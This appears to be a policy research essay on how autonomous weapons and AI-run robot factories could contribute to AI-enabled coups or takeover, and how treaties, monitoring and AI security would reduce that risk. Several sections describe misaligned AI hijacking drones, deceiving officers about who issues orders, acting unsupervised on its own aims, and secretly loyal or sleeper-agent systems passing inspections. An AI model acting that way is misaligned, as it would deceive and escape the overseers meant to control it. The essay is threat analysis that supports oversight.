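When the order reverses, the value of weapons limits almost triples and the value of monitoring falls by four-fifths. Securing AI systems scores the same in either order, which makes it attractive to anyone unsure of the order. But this result follows directly from the invented inputs, in which it removes the same fraction of the risk from every route. If many of the weapons in a coup were simple drones with very little AI, securing AI systems would remove less than 10% of the pre-AGI risk, and its score would also depend on the order.

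### How sure of the order someone would need to be

Let p be the pre-AGI share and q the post-AGI share. Weapons limits beat monitoring when

0.20p + 0.03q > 0.10q

which simplifies to p > 0.35q. So the pre-AGI route doesn't have to be the likelier one for weapons limits to come out ahead. It only has to account for a little over a third as much risk as the post-AGI route. If takeover without automated force keeps its 40%, the break-even comes at a pre-AGI share of about 16% and a post-AGI share of about 44%. The bar is this low because the example makes weapons limits twice as effective against their main target as monitoring is against its own.

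By the same arithmetic, monitoring scores higher than weapons limits only if a planner is more than 86% sure of the first set of shares. A planner who gives the first set an 80% chance and the second 20% has average shares of 18% for the pre-AGI route and 42% for the post-AGI route, so weapons limits score 0.049 and monitoring 0.042. Forecasts of AGI, robots and military automation are probably too uncertain to justify confidence above 86%, so a person could reasonably expect the post-AGI route to come first and still, on these inputs, prefer weapons limits to monitoring.

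The spillover matters as much as the order. If weapons limits remove 10% of post-AGI risk instead of 3%, they score 0.07 under the first set of shares, compared with 0.05 for monitoring. The two efforts tie at a spillover of 6%. At 10%, weapons limits remove as much post-AGI risk as monitoring does and also reduce pre-AGI risk, so they score higher under any order. So even though AGI will probably arrive before armies automate, it would be a mistake to drop weapons limits without also showing that fielded weapons matter little to a later takeover.

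Surveys don't yet supply good inputs for estimating what a safety effort is worth. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practice continued. With pragmatic safety measures, only five stayed above 10%, including centralisation of power and the category covering weapons and cyber attacks. But that category combines autonomous weapons with malware and bioweapons, and the survey counts events far smaller than a takeover as catastrophes, such as those causing a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The fall from 18 to five also doesn't show which risks safety measures would reduce most, because a risk that starts at 11% needs only a small reduction to drop below 10%.

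### Cost, politics and how many people already work on a problem

The fractions in the example assume that each effort succeeds. If a weapons treaty has a one in four chance of adoption, its score of 0.103 under the second set of shares falls to about 0.026. Securing AI systems would then score higher even if its chance of success were one in three. This adjustment is rough because efforts can partly succeed. A treaty that fails in the CCW, where a single state can block agreement, might still lead some countries to restrict their own weapons.

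Cost can also reverse a ranking. Under the first set of shares, securing AI systems removes twice as much risk as monitoring, but if it cost ten times as much, monitoring would remove five times as much risk per dollar. Safety measures can also have drawbacks that don't show up in the safety budget. In a RAND paper, Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh the risks in many settings. They find no straightforward regulation that would limit risky combinations of AGI and robots without drawbacks elsewhere, and they see a tension between security and economic competitiveness. A rule that removes a lot of risk could therefore be a poor choice if it also keeps useful robots out of hospitals and warehouses.

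The number of people already at work matters because the next person usually adds less than the last. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, writes the value of a little more work as

v = p × m

where p is the probability of facing a problem and m is the chance that one more unit of work solves it. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, he suggests, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Each doubling then helps about equally. A researcher who joins a field of ten adds ten times as much as one who joins a field of a hundred.

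Diplomats and campaigners have worked on autonomous weapons for years, while very few people work on monitoring robot production. Even if the whole campaign for weapons limits removed 20% of pre-AGI risk, most of that reduction might happen without new money. A donor should score each effort by the extra fraction of risk their money would remove. However, the total work in Cotton-Barratt's model includes future work. If governments will rush to monitor robot factories as soon as the robots become useful, monitoring is less neglected than it looks today.

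### When a danger arrives and when work on it must start

The latest safe date to start a safety effort is the date the danger arrives minus the effort's lead time, which is how long the effort takes to have an effect. A later danger can therefore need earlier action than a sooner one if the effort against it has a long enough lead time.

Suppose AI-built robots could become dangerous in 2035, and that checking AI systems for secret loyalties takes three years to set up. That work could start as late as 2032. Suppose armies' own weapons would become dangerous only in 2045, but that a treaty takes 20 years to negotiate, ratify and put into practice. Work on the treaty should then have started in 2025, even though the danger it addresses comes ten years after the danger from robots. These lead times are invented too, but the slow talks in the CCW make a long lead time for a treaty plausible.

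Efforts against the post-AGI route also have a lead-time problem, because factories can be built faster than governments usually write rules. Denain and Rivière find that a new robot factory in China could take six to nine months with unlimited funding, though ten to twelve is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Elsewhere a new factory usually takes at least two years, but US companies can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. A legislature that waited for construction to begin could have less than a year to pass a law and hire inspectors before the factory produced its first robots. It might have even less time for drones, since Ukraine expanded drone production in small workshops before it had large factories.

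According to the more careful estimates, AI-run industry would need several years to build enough robots for a takeover, so a government could still act after production began. But by then it would have to restrict companies that had already spent billions and customers who relied on the robots.

Safety efforts differ in how much value they lose when delayed, from almost none to most of it. Suppose that weapons limits would remove 3.5% of the risk if started now but only 1% if started in five years, because armies will by then have bought the weapons and built their plans around them. Suppose also that monitoring would remove 5% whether it starts now or in five years. A team that can do only one at a time should begin with weapons limits, even though monitoring removes more risk, because that order would remove 8.5% in total, compared with 6% if the team began with monitoring.

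There are good reasons to let some safety work wait. Cotton-Barratt points out that people know better what will help against a near problem than a distant one, which he calls nearsightedness. For example, rules that regulators write today for humanoid robots could miss the danger if AI-run factories mostly make small drones. Later AI may also do some of the work more cheaply. But neither reason justifies waiting if the opportunity will be gone by then, as it might be once an industry is rich enough to block regulation.

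### Why an early danger may deserve extra weight

Uncertainty about the date of AGI complicates the choice further. If AGI arrives soon, few people will have had time to prepare, so each person's work counts for more. Cotton-Barratt compares work on AI that arrives soon (S), which meant within 20 years of 2015, with work on AI that arrives in the following five decades (L):

v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

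The first ratio compares the probabilities of the two cases. The second compares how well current work fits each problem, which accounts for nearsightedness. The third compares the total resources each problem will receive before the solution is needed. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and took the medians, which give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra unit of work on early AI was therefore worth about three times as much as one on later AI, although the researchers thought early AI was much less likely.

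That calculation assumes that work today doesn't attract more work later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumes instead that each field grows exponentially from the work already done in it. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so in this model work on later AI is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

The inputs came from no more than eight people, who disagreed widely. Their values for the last ratio in the first model ranged from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying the lowest estimates of all three ratios gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The estimates are also more than a decade old, and the resources for AI safety and opinions about when AGI will arrive have changed since. The numbers shouldn't guide budgets now, but the reasoning about scarce time still applies.

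People will have only a few years to prepare if AGI arrives early, which favours the post-AGI route, but decades if it arrives late, which favours the pre-AGI route. Extra safety work on the post-AGI route may therefore be worth more than that route's share of the risk suggests, unless the work is something like a treaty that would take most of those decades.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape the portfolio of work that people take on together. One organisation could prepare for AGI in 2030 while another spends twenty years on a treaty. Each choice would look badly wrong in some futures, but the community as a whole would depend less on any one forecast being right.

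### Routes that feed each other

The model divides the risk into shares that add up to 100%, as if each takeover belonged to only one route. Epidemiologists have had a similar problem with the attributable fraction, which estimates how much of a disease would disappear if people were no longer exposed to one of its causes. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains that these fractions usually add up to more than 100%. If a heart attack needed both high blood pressure and high cholesterol, removing either would have prevented it, so it counts towards both fractions.

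Takeovers could also have joint causes. Misaligned AI might hijack an army's drones and use them to guard the factories where it builds its own robots. If the takeover needed both the drones and the factories, it counts fully toward both routes. Counting it only under the post-AGI route would understate the value of weapons limits.

A share also depends on how broadly someone defines the route. Levine notes that if being over 15 counted as a risk factor for breast cancer, it could account for every case without explaining any of them. Similarly, a campaigner could raise the pre-AGI route's share to nearly 100% by defining it as any takeover that uses technology from before AGI, but this wouldn't make a weapons treaty more effective. Levine recommends asking what a specific intervention would change. "Weapons limits" is too vague for this, because a cap on the number of drones would leave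 a plotter with fewer to hijack, while a rule that a person must approve each attack might not change the number.

Takeover without automated force may also depend on the post-AGI route. AI that gained power through persuasion or hacking would still need people to maintain its computers, at least at first. According to *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, AI that turned on those people would undermine its own survival. Cotra has argued that any durable takeover requires self-sufficiency, but in her debate with Lee she claims only that self-sufficiency seems necessary for AI to drive humanity extinct. This narrower claim is easier to defend, because rulers have often held power for decades over people whose labour they needed.

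Some takeovers that began without force might still need robots to maintain control. If half of them did, and monitoring stopped a tenth of that half, monitoring's score would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 under the first set of shares and from 0.01 to 0.03 under the second. Forethought similarly argues that many routes to takeover go through AI control of new physical infrastructure, so a faster buildout could bring takeover sooner.

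Blocking one route might only delay a takeover. A treaty might prevent a coup in 2040, but the same ruler could succeed in 2050 with robots from AI-run factories. *Causal models in epidemiology* describes a similar problem with asthma, where a chemical at work may bring on a case that would have developed later anyway. The usual formulas for attributable fractions can't account for such cases. If half of the pre-AGI takeovers that weapons limits prevented happened later anyway, the score for weapons limits under the second set of shares would fall from 0.103 to 0.053. That is still higher than the score for monitoring but only about half the score for securing AI systems. A ten-year delay could be valuable, but only if people used the time to make the second attempt harder.

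### When adding up the scores goes wrong

Adding up risk reductions works well when the risks are small. It works less well when they are large, because a society has to survive every one of them. Avoiding a coup in 2040 gains it little if it falls to a takeover in 2041. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) therefore multiply the chances of surviving several independent dangers. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%. Raising the second to 80% looks like a far bigger improvement but gives only 3.2%.

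For the routes, the size of this effect depends on the actual probabilities, which the shares don't show. Suppose the chance of takeover is 5% by the post-AGI route and 1% by the pre-AGI route. Removing one percentage point from the first is worth only about 4% more than removing one from the second. If the chances are 50% and 10%, it is worth 80% more. Someone who thinks takeover is likely should therefore put more of their effort into the largest risk than the simple scores suggest, if they can reduce it. Elga and colleagues also found that people tend not to do this. When 783 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks, they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the dangers that people were least likely to survive.

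Combinations of efforts need their own estimates, because two efforts may prevent some of the same takeovers. If monitoring and securing AI systems each independently stopped 10% of post-AGI takeovers, together they would stop 19%, because 81% (0.9 × 0.9) would still succeed. The overlap here is only one percentage point, but it would be large if both efforts depended on the same whistleblower.

Some efforts could make others less effective. A developer might protect its best AI from theft by giving only a few staff access to it, which would make it easier for those staff to use the AI in a coup. Weapons limits might encourage armies to buy general-purpose robots that no treaty counts as weapons. Other efforts depend on each other. Inspectors might use AI to search satellite images for unusual factories, but if a plotter secretly controlled that AI, monitoring could remove no risk until someone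 secured the AI.

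## How could weapons fielded before AGI still contribute to a takeover?

Weapons that couldn't support a takeover by themselves might still contribute to one after AGI. Suppose AGI arrives in 2032 and AI-run factories need five more years to build a new automated force. Armies would own millions of drones and ground robots throughout those years, and a plotter or a misaligned AI could try to use them. This is the main reason not to dismiss today's weapons programmes, even if the post-AGI route is more likely.

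Weapons fielded before AGI could contribute to a takeover in four ways. Capable AI, or people using it, might seize weapons that armies already have. Choices that armies make now about whom military AI obeys might carry over to later systems. Officers might get used to letting machines decide. And drone factories might give AI-run industry more production capacity to start from.

### Seizing weapons that armies already have

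For a takeover using hacked weapons to succeed, an army must first field many software-controlled weapons. An attacker must then gain a large lead in hacking ability over the people who defend those weapons. The attacker has to take control of enough weapons at once, disable many of the others, and hold the seat of government before anyone restores control.

Forethought judged in April 2025 that military systems weren't yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. That judgement probably still holds. Ukraine's drone output has grown a lot since then, but people still have to unpack, charge, arm and launch the drones, so a hacker who controlled the software of stored drones couldn't use them without human help.

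Variety also protects armies, because an attacker may need ten separate break-ins to take over ten types of drone with unrelated software. Forethought expects this protection to weaken if AI from one leading developer designs most military systems, because rushed designs might reuse the same software and share the same flaws. Weapons fielded before AGI would be safer in this respect, unless armies upgrade them with the new AI. Such upgrades seem likely, since new software usually costs much less than a new fleet, and they could give the old drones the same weaknesses as the new ones.

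### Whether a fraction of the forces is enough

Research on coups partly supports Forethought's claim that a few battalions can be enough to seize power if the rest of the army stays out.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers in Ghana who had joined or opposed them. According to Orbach's review of Singh's book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the officers said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They backed the side they expected to win. Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they think everyone else will choose. Officers are also reluctant to fire on their own army or to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause, which helps explain why coups rarely involve much bloodshed, according to The Strategy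 Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

A minority can therefore win by making its victory look settled. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, suggests in an interview with Filan (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*) that control of 10% of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designers might well make inaction the default because it looks cautious.

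The historical success rate of coups may be weaker support than it seems. The online text *coups and regimes* counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that this rate mostly reflects how plotters choose their moment, because they wait until their prospects justify the risk of execution. A hacker who happened to gain control of a few battalions' worth of robots therefore shouldn't assume an even chance.

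Several failed coups show how a plotter can lose despite a strong start. In the Soviet Union in 1991, Orbach writes, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's camp persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were weak and losing their troops. The plotters came to doubt that soldiers would obey them and called off an attack on the parliament. In Turkey in 2016, rebels captured a major television station, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. In Tokyo in 1936, more than a thousand soldiers revolted and occupied large parts of the city centre. Some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt.

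Machines would have changed some of these cases more than others. The Soviet plotters would have had no reason to doubt their forces if they had surrounded the parliament with obedient robots. A crowd might not have stopped an unmanned tank whose controller was willing to kill. But obedient machines wouldn't have kept undecided officers on the rebels' side in Tokyo after the emperor spoke. A plotter with a tenth of an army's machines still has to persuade or frighten the people who control the rest.

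Governments can make it harder for plotters to keep other forces out of the fight. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) uses data from many countries and sixteen case studies to show that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who balance the army with other security forces, mainly because some soldiers then have an incentive to resist. But De Bruin explains in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that rival forces can also breed resentment in the army, provoke new coup attempts and make civil war more likely.

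Where a force is stationed may matter more than its size. Across 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, Matthews (2025) finds that capturing the leader makes success significantly more likely, and that independent presidential guards make capture much less likely. A few hundred robots guarding a palace could therefore be more useful to a plotter than 10,000 drones at a distant front. If a government automated its presidential guard, which is one of its best defences against a coup, the guard might become the most useful system for a plotter to hack.

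Singh's theory may also understate how much firepower a plotter needs. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Singh finds that coups by senior officers succeed more often, which he attributes to their influence over what others expect. But a review in Australian Outlook notes that higher rank may simply bring more hard power. If so, a plotter might need a larger share of the army than Singh suggests.

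The argument that a fraction of military force is enough for a takeover fits a human plotter better than a misaligned AI. Officers who join the winning side in a coup can expect to keep their jobs under the new ruler. An AI that openly turned drones on the whole country would give them no such option, so they would have a strong reason to fight. The AI would have a better chance if it worked through a human ally or deceived officers into thinking its orders came from their usual commanders.

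A misaligned AI would also have to keep control. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. An AI that seized drones would still have this problem if it needed people to run power stations and replace parts. Using the drones to guard its own factories would help only if the factories could produce a lasting force before the drones ran out of ammunition and spares.

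### Whom military AI obeys

An army starts deciding whom a military machine will obey when it buys the machine. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) describes two stages of a purchase. The army writes testable requirements before it invites bids. Later, the contract sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for certain failures. The paper covers international law and responsible military use, not coups, but the same stages matter for preventing them. If neither the requirements nor the contract mentions illegal orders at home, the supplier has little reason to train the machine to refuse them, and the army may never test whether it would.

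The US Air Force's F-35 fighter programme began in the mid-1990s and delivered its first aircraft in 2011. Many militaries are under pressure to buy AI faster. In January 2026, the US Secretary of War directed his department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force. Goussac and Boulanin warn that states in a hurry might cut the steps they use to meet their legal duties. They also think reform could strengthen those steps, for example by making someone accountable for each decision as the military updates a system.

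Military AI could become singularly loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. Forethought notes that military AI today only follows instructions and leaves human operators to make sure its actions are legal. The operators provide a check as long as they can refuse. If an army later removes them but keeps software that obeys every properly authorised command, nobody between the leader and the weapon would be responsible for judging the order.

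US soldiers are loyal to the Constitution, but Davidson suggests that under current law it might be legal to program military robots simply to follow the president as commander-in-chief.

Requiring AI weapons to refuse illegal orders would help, but the requirement is hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the courts and the legislature may disagree about what the law says, and the weapons' AI may lack the information to judge between them. Forethought adds that a military leader could use AI to craft justifications that persuade the weapons' AI to support a coup. A rule that blocks plainly illegal orders might therefore fail when an order comes with a plausible legal opinion.

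An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution but covertly works for someone else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI developer is the most likely person to arrange this. The executive would first replace employees with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until systems that share it design or control an army's weapons.

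By the time the army inspected the weapons, it might be too late to detect a secret loyalty, because the AI would try to pass the tests and the inspectors might have weaker AI than the developer. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought considers today's examples basic and easy to discover, and thinks it would currently be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. That could change once AI does most AI research and few employees are left to notice.

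Most weapons of 2026 are too simple to be loyal to anyone in this sense. A module that steers a drone towards a truck can't form a plan on an executive's behalf, although someone could still hide a flaw in the module. So before AGI, armies mainly settle the rules of command and the tests that suppliers have to pass. Those rules needn't last, because an army can rewrite software much more easily than it can redesign an aircraft, and a legislature that noticed the danger in 2032 could still demand changes. Early choices matter most if they become precedents that powerful people defend. For example, a president whose first robots obey him personally will have a reason to want the same from later ones.

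The two dangers also call for different command rules. Weapons that can refuse orders are less useful to a human plotter, but a misaligned AI could use the same freedom to ignore legitimate commanders, and its disobedience might at first look like respect for the law. Weapons that obey every order are easier to recall, but also easier to use in a coup. Forethought recommends safeguards including a shutdown switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement, which could reduce this conflict.

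### Getting used to machines that decide

An army can gradually remove people from decisions by changing its doctrine, the official guidance on how it fights. At first, an officer approves every target but has only a few seconds to look at each one. The approval becomes a formality, and the army cuts the staff and training that a proper check would need. When more capable AI arrives, commanders let it choose targets across a whole front, then plan operations. If they later want to take those decisions back, they may have too few trained people.

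The evidence for this sequence is mostly indirect. Drone pilots in Ukraine already let software fly the last stretch of many flights, but they usually still choose the target. It isn't clear that trusting software to hit a truck would make generals more willing to let software run a military campaign.

Armies could delegate to AI most hastily in smaller wars. In 2024, there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang suggest three ways the danger of losing control of AI could be increased by civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that don't set great powers directly against each other.

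Armies under time pressure might field AI before making it safe, and might give it risky permissions, such as access to secret communications or the power to act without approval. The case for this is strongest in fragile states, where a long war leaves too few officials and officers and AI could fill the empty posts. If something went wrong in a war zone, outsiders might not see it, might not be able to tell that AI was responsible, or might lack the legal authority or safe access needed to shut the system down.

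Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their analysis and don't estimate its size. It depends entirely on whether states and armed groups outside the great powers get highly capable AI. War could also make commanders more cautious, because a weapon that behaves unpredictably might lose them a battle. Safer AI may be just as capable, in which case commanders in a hurry would have no reason to choose the less safe kind. AI could also strengthen a weak government by improving its records and reducing corruption, if it helped officials supervise instead of replacing them.

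Even if armies become used to delegation before AGI, that habit may not change what they do afterwards. If AGI gives them an overwhelming advantage, they will probably delegate regardless of their earlier doctrine. If it performs badly, they may take decisions back. Habit would matter most if the military advantage were modest, because experienced officers could otherwise have persuaded armies to keep people in charge.

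Weapons fielded before AGI would help a human plotter mainly by reducing the number of people who have to agree to a takeover. If doctrine lets one officer supervise a thousand drones, the plotter needs to recruit only that officer, where a coup once needed hundreds of soldiers. A misaligned AI would mainly gain time without close supervision. It could spend months making small decisions that favour its own aims before anyone reviewed them, and a war would provide innocent explanations for many of the results.

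### How much a larger industrial start is worth

Drone factories, parts suppliers and trained workers could all help AI-run industry grow. How much time they save depends on how quickly that industry doubles. If output starts at N and doubles every T years, the time it needs to reach a target F is

t = T × log₂(F / N)

Suppose AI-run industry needs to make 100 million robots a year, and its output doubles every year. If output starts at 100,000 a year, it has to grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten years. If it starts at a million, it has to grow a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 years. Starting with ten times the output saves about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), whatever the target is.

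| Doubling time | Time that a tenfold larger start saves |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.3 months |
| 6 months | 20 months |
| 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years |

A tenfold advantage therefore saves only a few months if industry doubles very quickly. If each doubling took about a year, as Forethought estimates for the first, the advantage would save about 3.3 years, and losing that much time would matter a lot to anyone trying to make AI safe. But the real saving is smaller, for two reasons.

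Growth may speed up as factories gain experience. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every two doublings of the robot population, which is within Forethought's range. If the first two doublings take a year each, the next two take six months each, and so on, so ten doublings take just under four years. If the larger industry starts at the same growth rate, it avoids only the last 3.3 doublings, which are the fastest, and saves about three and a half months. If it has already gained the experience of the first 3.3 doublings from its earlier production, it skips those slower ones instead and saves about 2.7 years. Robot makers would probably learn something about motors, batteries and cameras from making drones, but much less about hands and walking, so the saving for humanoids should be closer to three and a half months.

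Making the drone industry ten times larger also expands only one part of the economy. An assembly plant can't reproduce itself, and AI-run industry needs electricity, metals, chips and machine tools as well. If drone makers account for 1% of the industrial base that has to grow, a tenfold increase in their part raises the whole base by only 9%. That saves about an eighth of a doubling, or roughly six weeks if the economy doubles every year. If some other part of the economy limits growth, extra drone factories might save no time at all.

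These calculations matter most for a misaligned AI that needs an economy able to run without people. A human plotter who wants to seize one capital may not need any doublings. If a coup required a million drones and the country's factories already made ten million a year, five weeks of production would be enough. At a million a year, production would take twelve months, giving workers and inspectors much more time to notice where the drones were going. Starting with ten times the capacity would therefore cut the production time tenfold. The plotter would still need workers to keep coming to the factory and suppliers to keep sending parts, unless the drones were already in storage.

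Trained people are also more useful to a human plotter than to an AI. Kempkey and colleagues describe how experience in war zones can spread practical skills, such as using drones under real conditions and avoiding an enemy's defences. They cite reports that people linked to drug cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion for drone training. That training can't explain the rise in cartel drone attacks in Mexico from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, which came before the reports. So far, human skill has spread rather than knowledge of AI. A human plotter could hire veterans who have that skill. AI could learn from their records and instructions, but it would still need people's cooperation wherever it lacked machines that could do the work.

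A larger stock of weapons can also make a takeover harder. If an army has ten times as many drones, a company secretly building a robot force to defeat it may have to keep building for longer and risk discovery. The army keeps this advantage only as long as its drones obey lawful commanders. If the drones stopped obeying, an army that had replaced most of its soldiers with them would have few people left to fight.

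## What would limits on autonomous weapons do for takeover risk?

Some proposed limits on autonomous weapons would make a takeover harder, because they keep people involved in using weapons that a plotter or a misaligned AI might try to hijack. States have discussed limits for more than a decade, mainly to protect civilians and soldiers in war, and nobody designed the proposals to prevent a takeover. Under them, armies could still own millions of remotely piloted drones, which capable AI could fly. The proposals would also do very little about robots that AI-run factories build later.

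### What campaigners ask for, and why

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants much the same rules as Stop Killer Robots. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't control, and limit the rest. The wording in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would prohibit any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. That would rule out a drone that searches for soldiers but could allow one that searches for tanks.

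The ICRC would also restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A tank is a military target wherever it is, but a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning might be carrying commuters by the time a weapon strikes it.

The argument for these rules is mostly humanitarian. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the laws of war, for instance by killing wounded or surrendering soldiers.

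Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit and opposes campaigning for a ban, disputes the related argument that killing by machine is worse because nobody makes a moral judgement about it. In an artillery strike, he writes, an observer requests fire, other people check the coordinates, and a crew fires the guns. No single person deliberates about whether the killing is moral. If innocent people die, the blame often falls on a commander whose procedures were bad, and it could fall on an engineer in the same way. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about responsibility, but it doesn't answer the ICRC's worry, because a machine that can't recognise a surrender will kill people who are trying to surrender, no matter who is blamed.

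The humanitarian case for limiting autonomous weapons does not depend on the risk of takeover. It may be enough to justify a treaty, but we can't use it to judge whether the treaty would prevent a coup.

One of the ICRC's concerns does apply to coups. The ICRC warns that weapons built to attack people in war could spread to law enforcement and other security work. If a drone can find soldiers in a trench, a coup plotter could also use it against a crowd outside a parliament.

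### Where the talks stand

The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, its group of governmental experts agreed on 4 September 2026 on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. The chair described this work at a preparatory meeting for the November Review Conference (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). The states had finally agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. But Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded changes at the last minute and that the text had lost important paragraphs. The August draft already lacked a ban on weapons that target people, and the ICRC was still calling for one after the November conference, according to A News.

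On 29 October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Five voted against it: the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* ("Countries face the challenge of regulating 'killer robots'"). The resolution can't create a treaty by itself, and the number of supporters has hardly changed in a year; the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6.

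The Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate" in the mandate. Brazil's ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

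The main opponents of a binding treaty have taken somewhat different positions:

- **Russia** told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It wants each state to decide how people should control these weapons, and claims that the weapons have big advantages under the laws of war.
- **The United States** wants more work on how existing law applies, with states voluntarily exchanging information about their practice. In October it proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, Excélsior reports.
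- **Israel** also opposes binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) named it, with Russia, the United States and India, as primarily responsible for blocking negotiations at the previous Review Conference.

China's position is less clear. It told the September meeting that it supports developing rules within the CCW by consensus. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous, because it favours a binding treaty only once conditions are ripe.

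Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations in November. They may be able to avoid the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of its members can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). A majority is 65 states, and the campaign counts 66 members that say they are ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

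Two changes of mind would end that majority. A state that is ready to negotiate may also still be unwilling to go ahead without Russia and the United States. France, for example, would accept a mandate to negotiate but told the September meeting it would work towards one that everyone could support.

### What the proposed rules would change

Weapons fielded before AGI could contribute to a takeover through hijacking, rules about whom they obey, habits of delegation, and extra industrial capacity. The table compares these dangers with the ICRC's proposed ban and with rules from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December working draft. The final version omits some of the draft's rules, including, according to France, limits on a weapon changing its own mission.

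| Proposed rule | How it could hinder a takeover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons that target people (ICRC) | A plotter finds fewer weapons suited to controlling soldiers or crowds | Piloted drones, and weapons that attack vehicles |
| Limits on the area, duration and number of attacks | An officer can't leave a large force to act alone for long | A hijacker may be able to remove limits set in software |
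| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | A government can stop hijacked weapons | A plotter who controls the switch can stop loyal ones |
| No significant change to the mission without a person | It is harder for a misaligned AI to give weapons new tasks | A human plotter can still change the mission |
| A responsible chain of command | Someone has to answer for each operation | The plotter may be at the top of the chain |
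| Testing and legal review | Inspectors may find flaws or hidden functions | The tests concern the laws of war, not loyalty at home |

The deactivation rule could be the most useful of these rules against hijacking. If a government could shut down stolen drones within minutes, the attacker would lose them before securing the capital. But an attacker also needs to disable the weapons the government still controls, and a single switch for the whole army would be ideal for that. Separate switches for separate units would be safer, though the draft doesn't require them.

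The rules on review matter because armies will probably upgrade their old drones with AGI-written software. Under the December draft, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. The United States and France told the September meeting that the question of reviewing modified weapons needs more work, so a future agreement might not cover these software upgrades.

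The draft does little to restrict whom military AI obeys. It requires a responsible chain of command, but a head of state who orders a coup is at the top of that chain. The draft also concerns the laws of armed conflict, while a coup might begin in peacetime with robots surrounding a parliament. A rule against this would have to bar weapons from helping anyone seize power illegally, and the draft contains no such rule.

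Limits on autonomous weapons also wouldn't cover AI that only advises commanders, which the UN handles separately. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), one resolution set up informal discussions of military AI in general, and another demanded human control over nuclear command systems. The second passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. Neither resolution would stop officers from hacking an AI adviser to convince the army that a coup had already succeeded.

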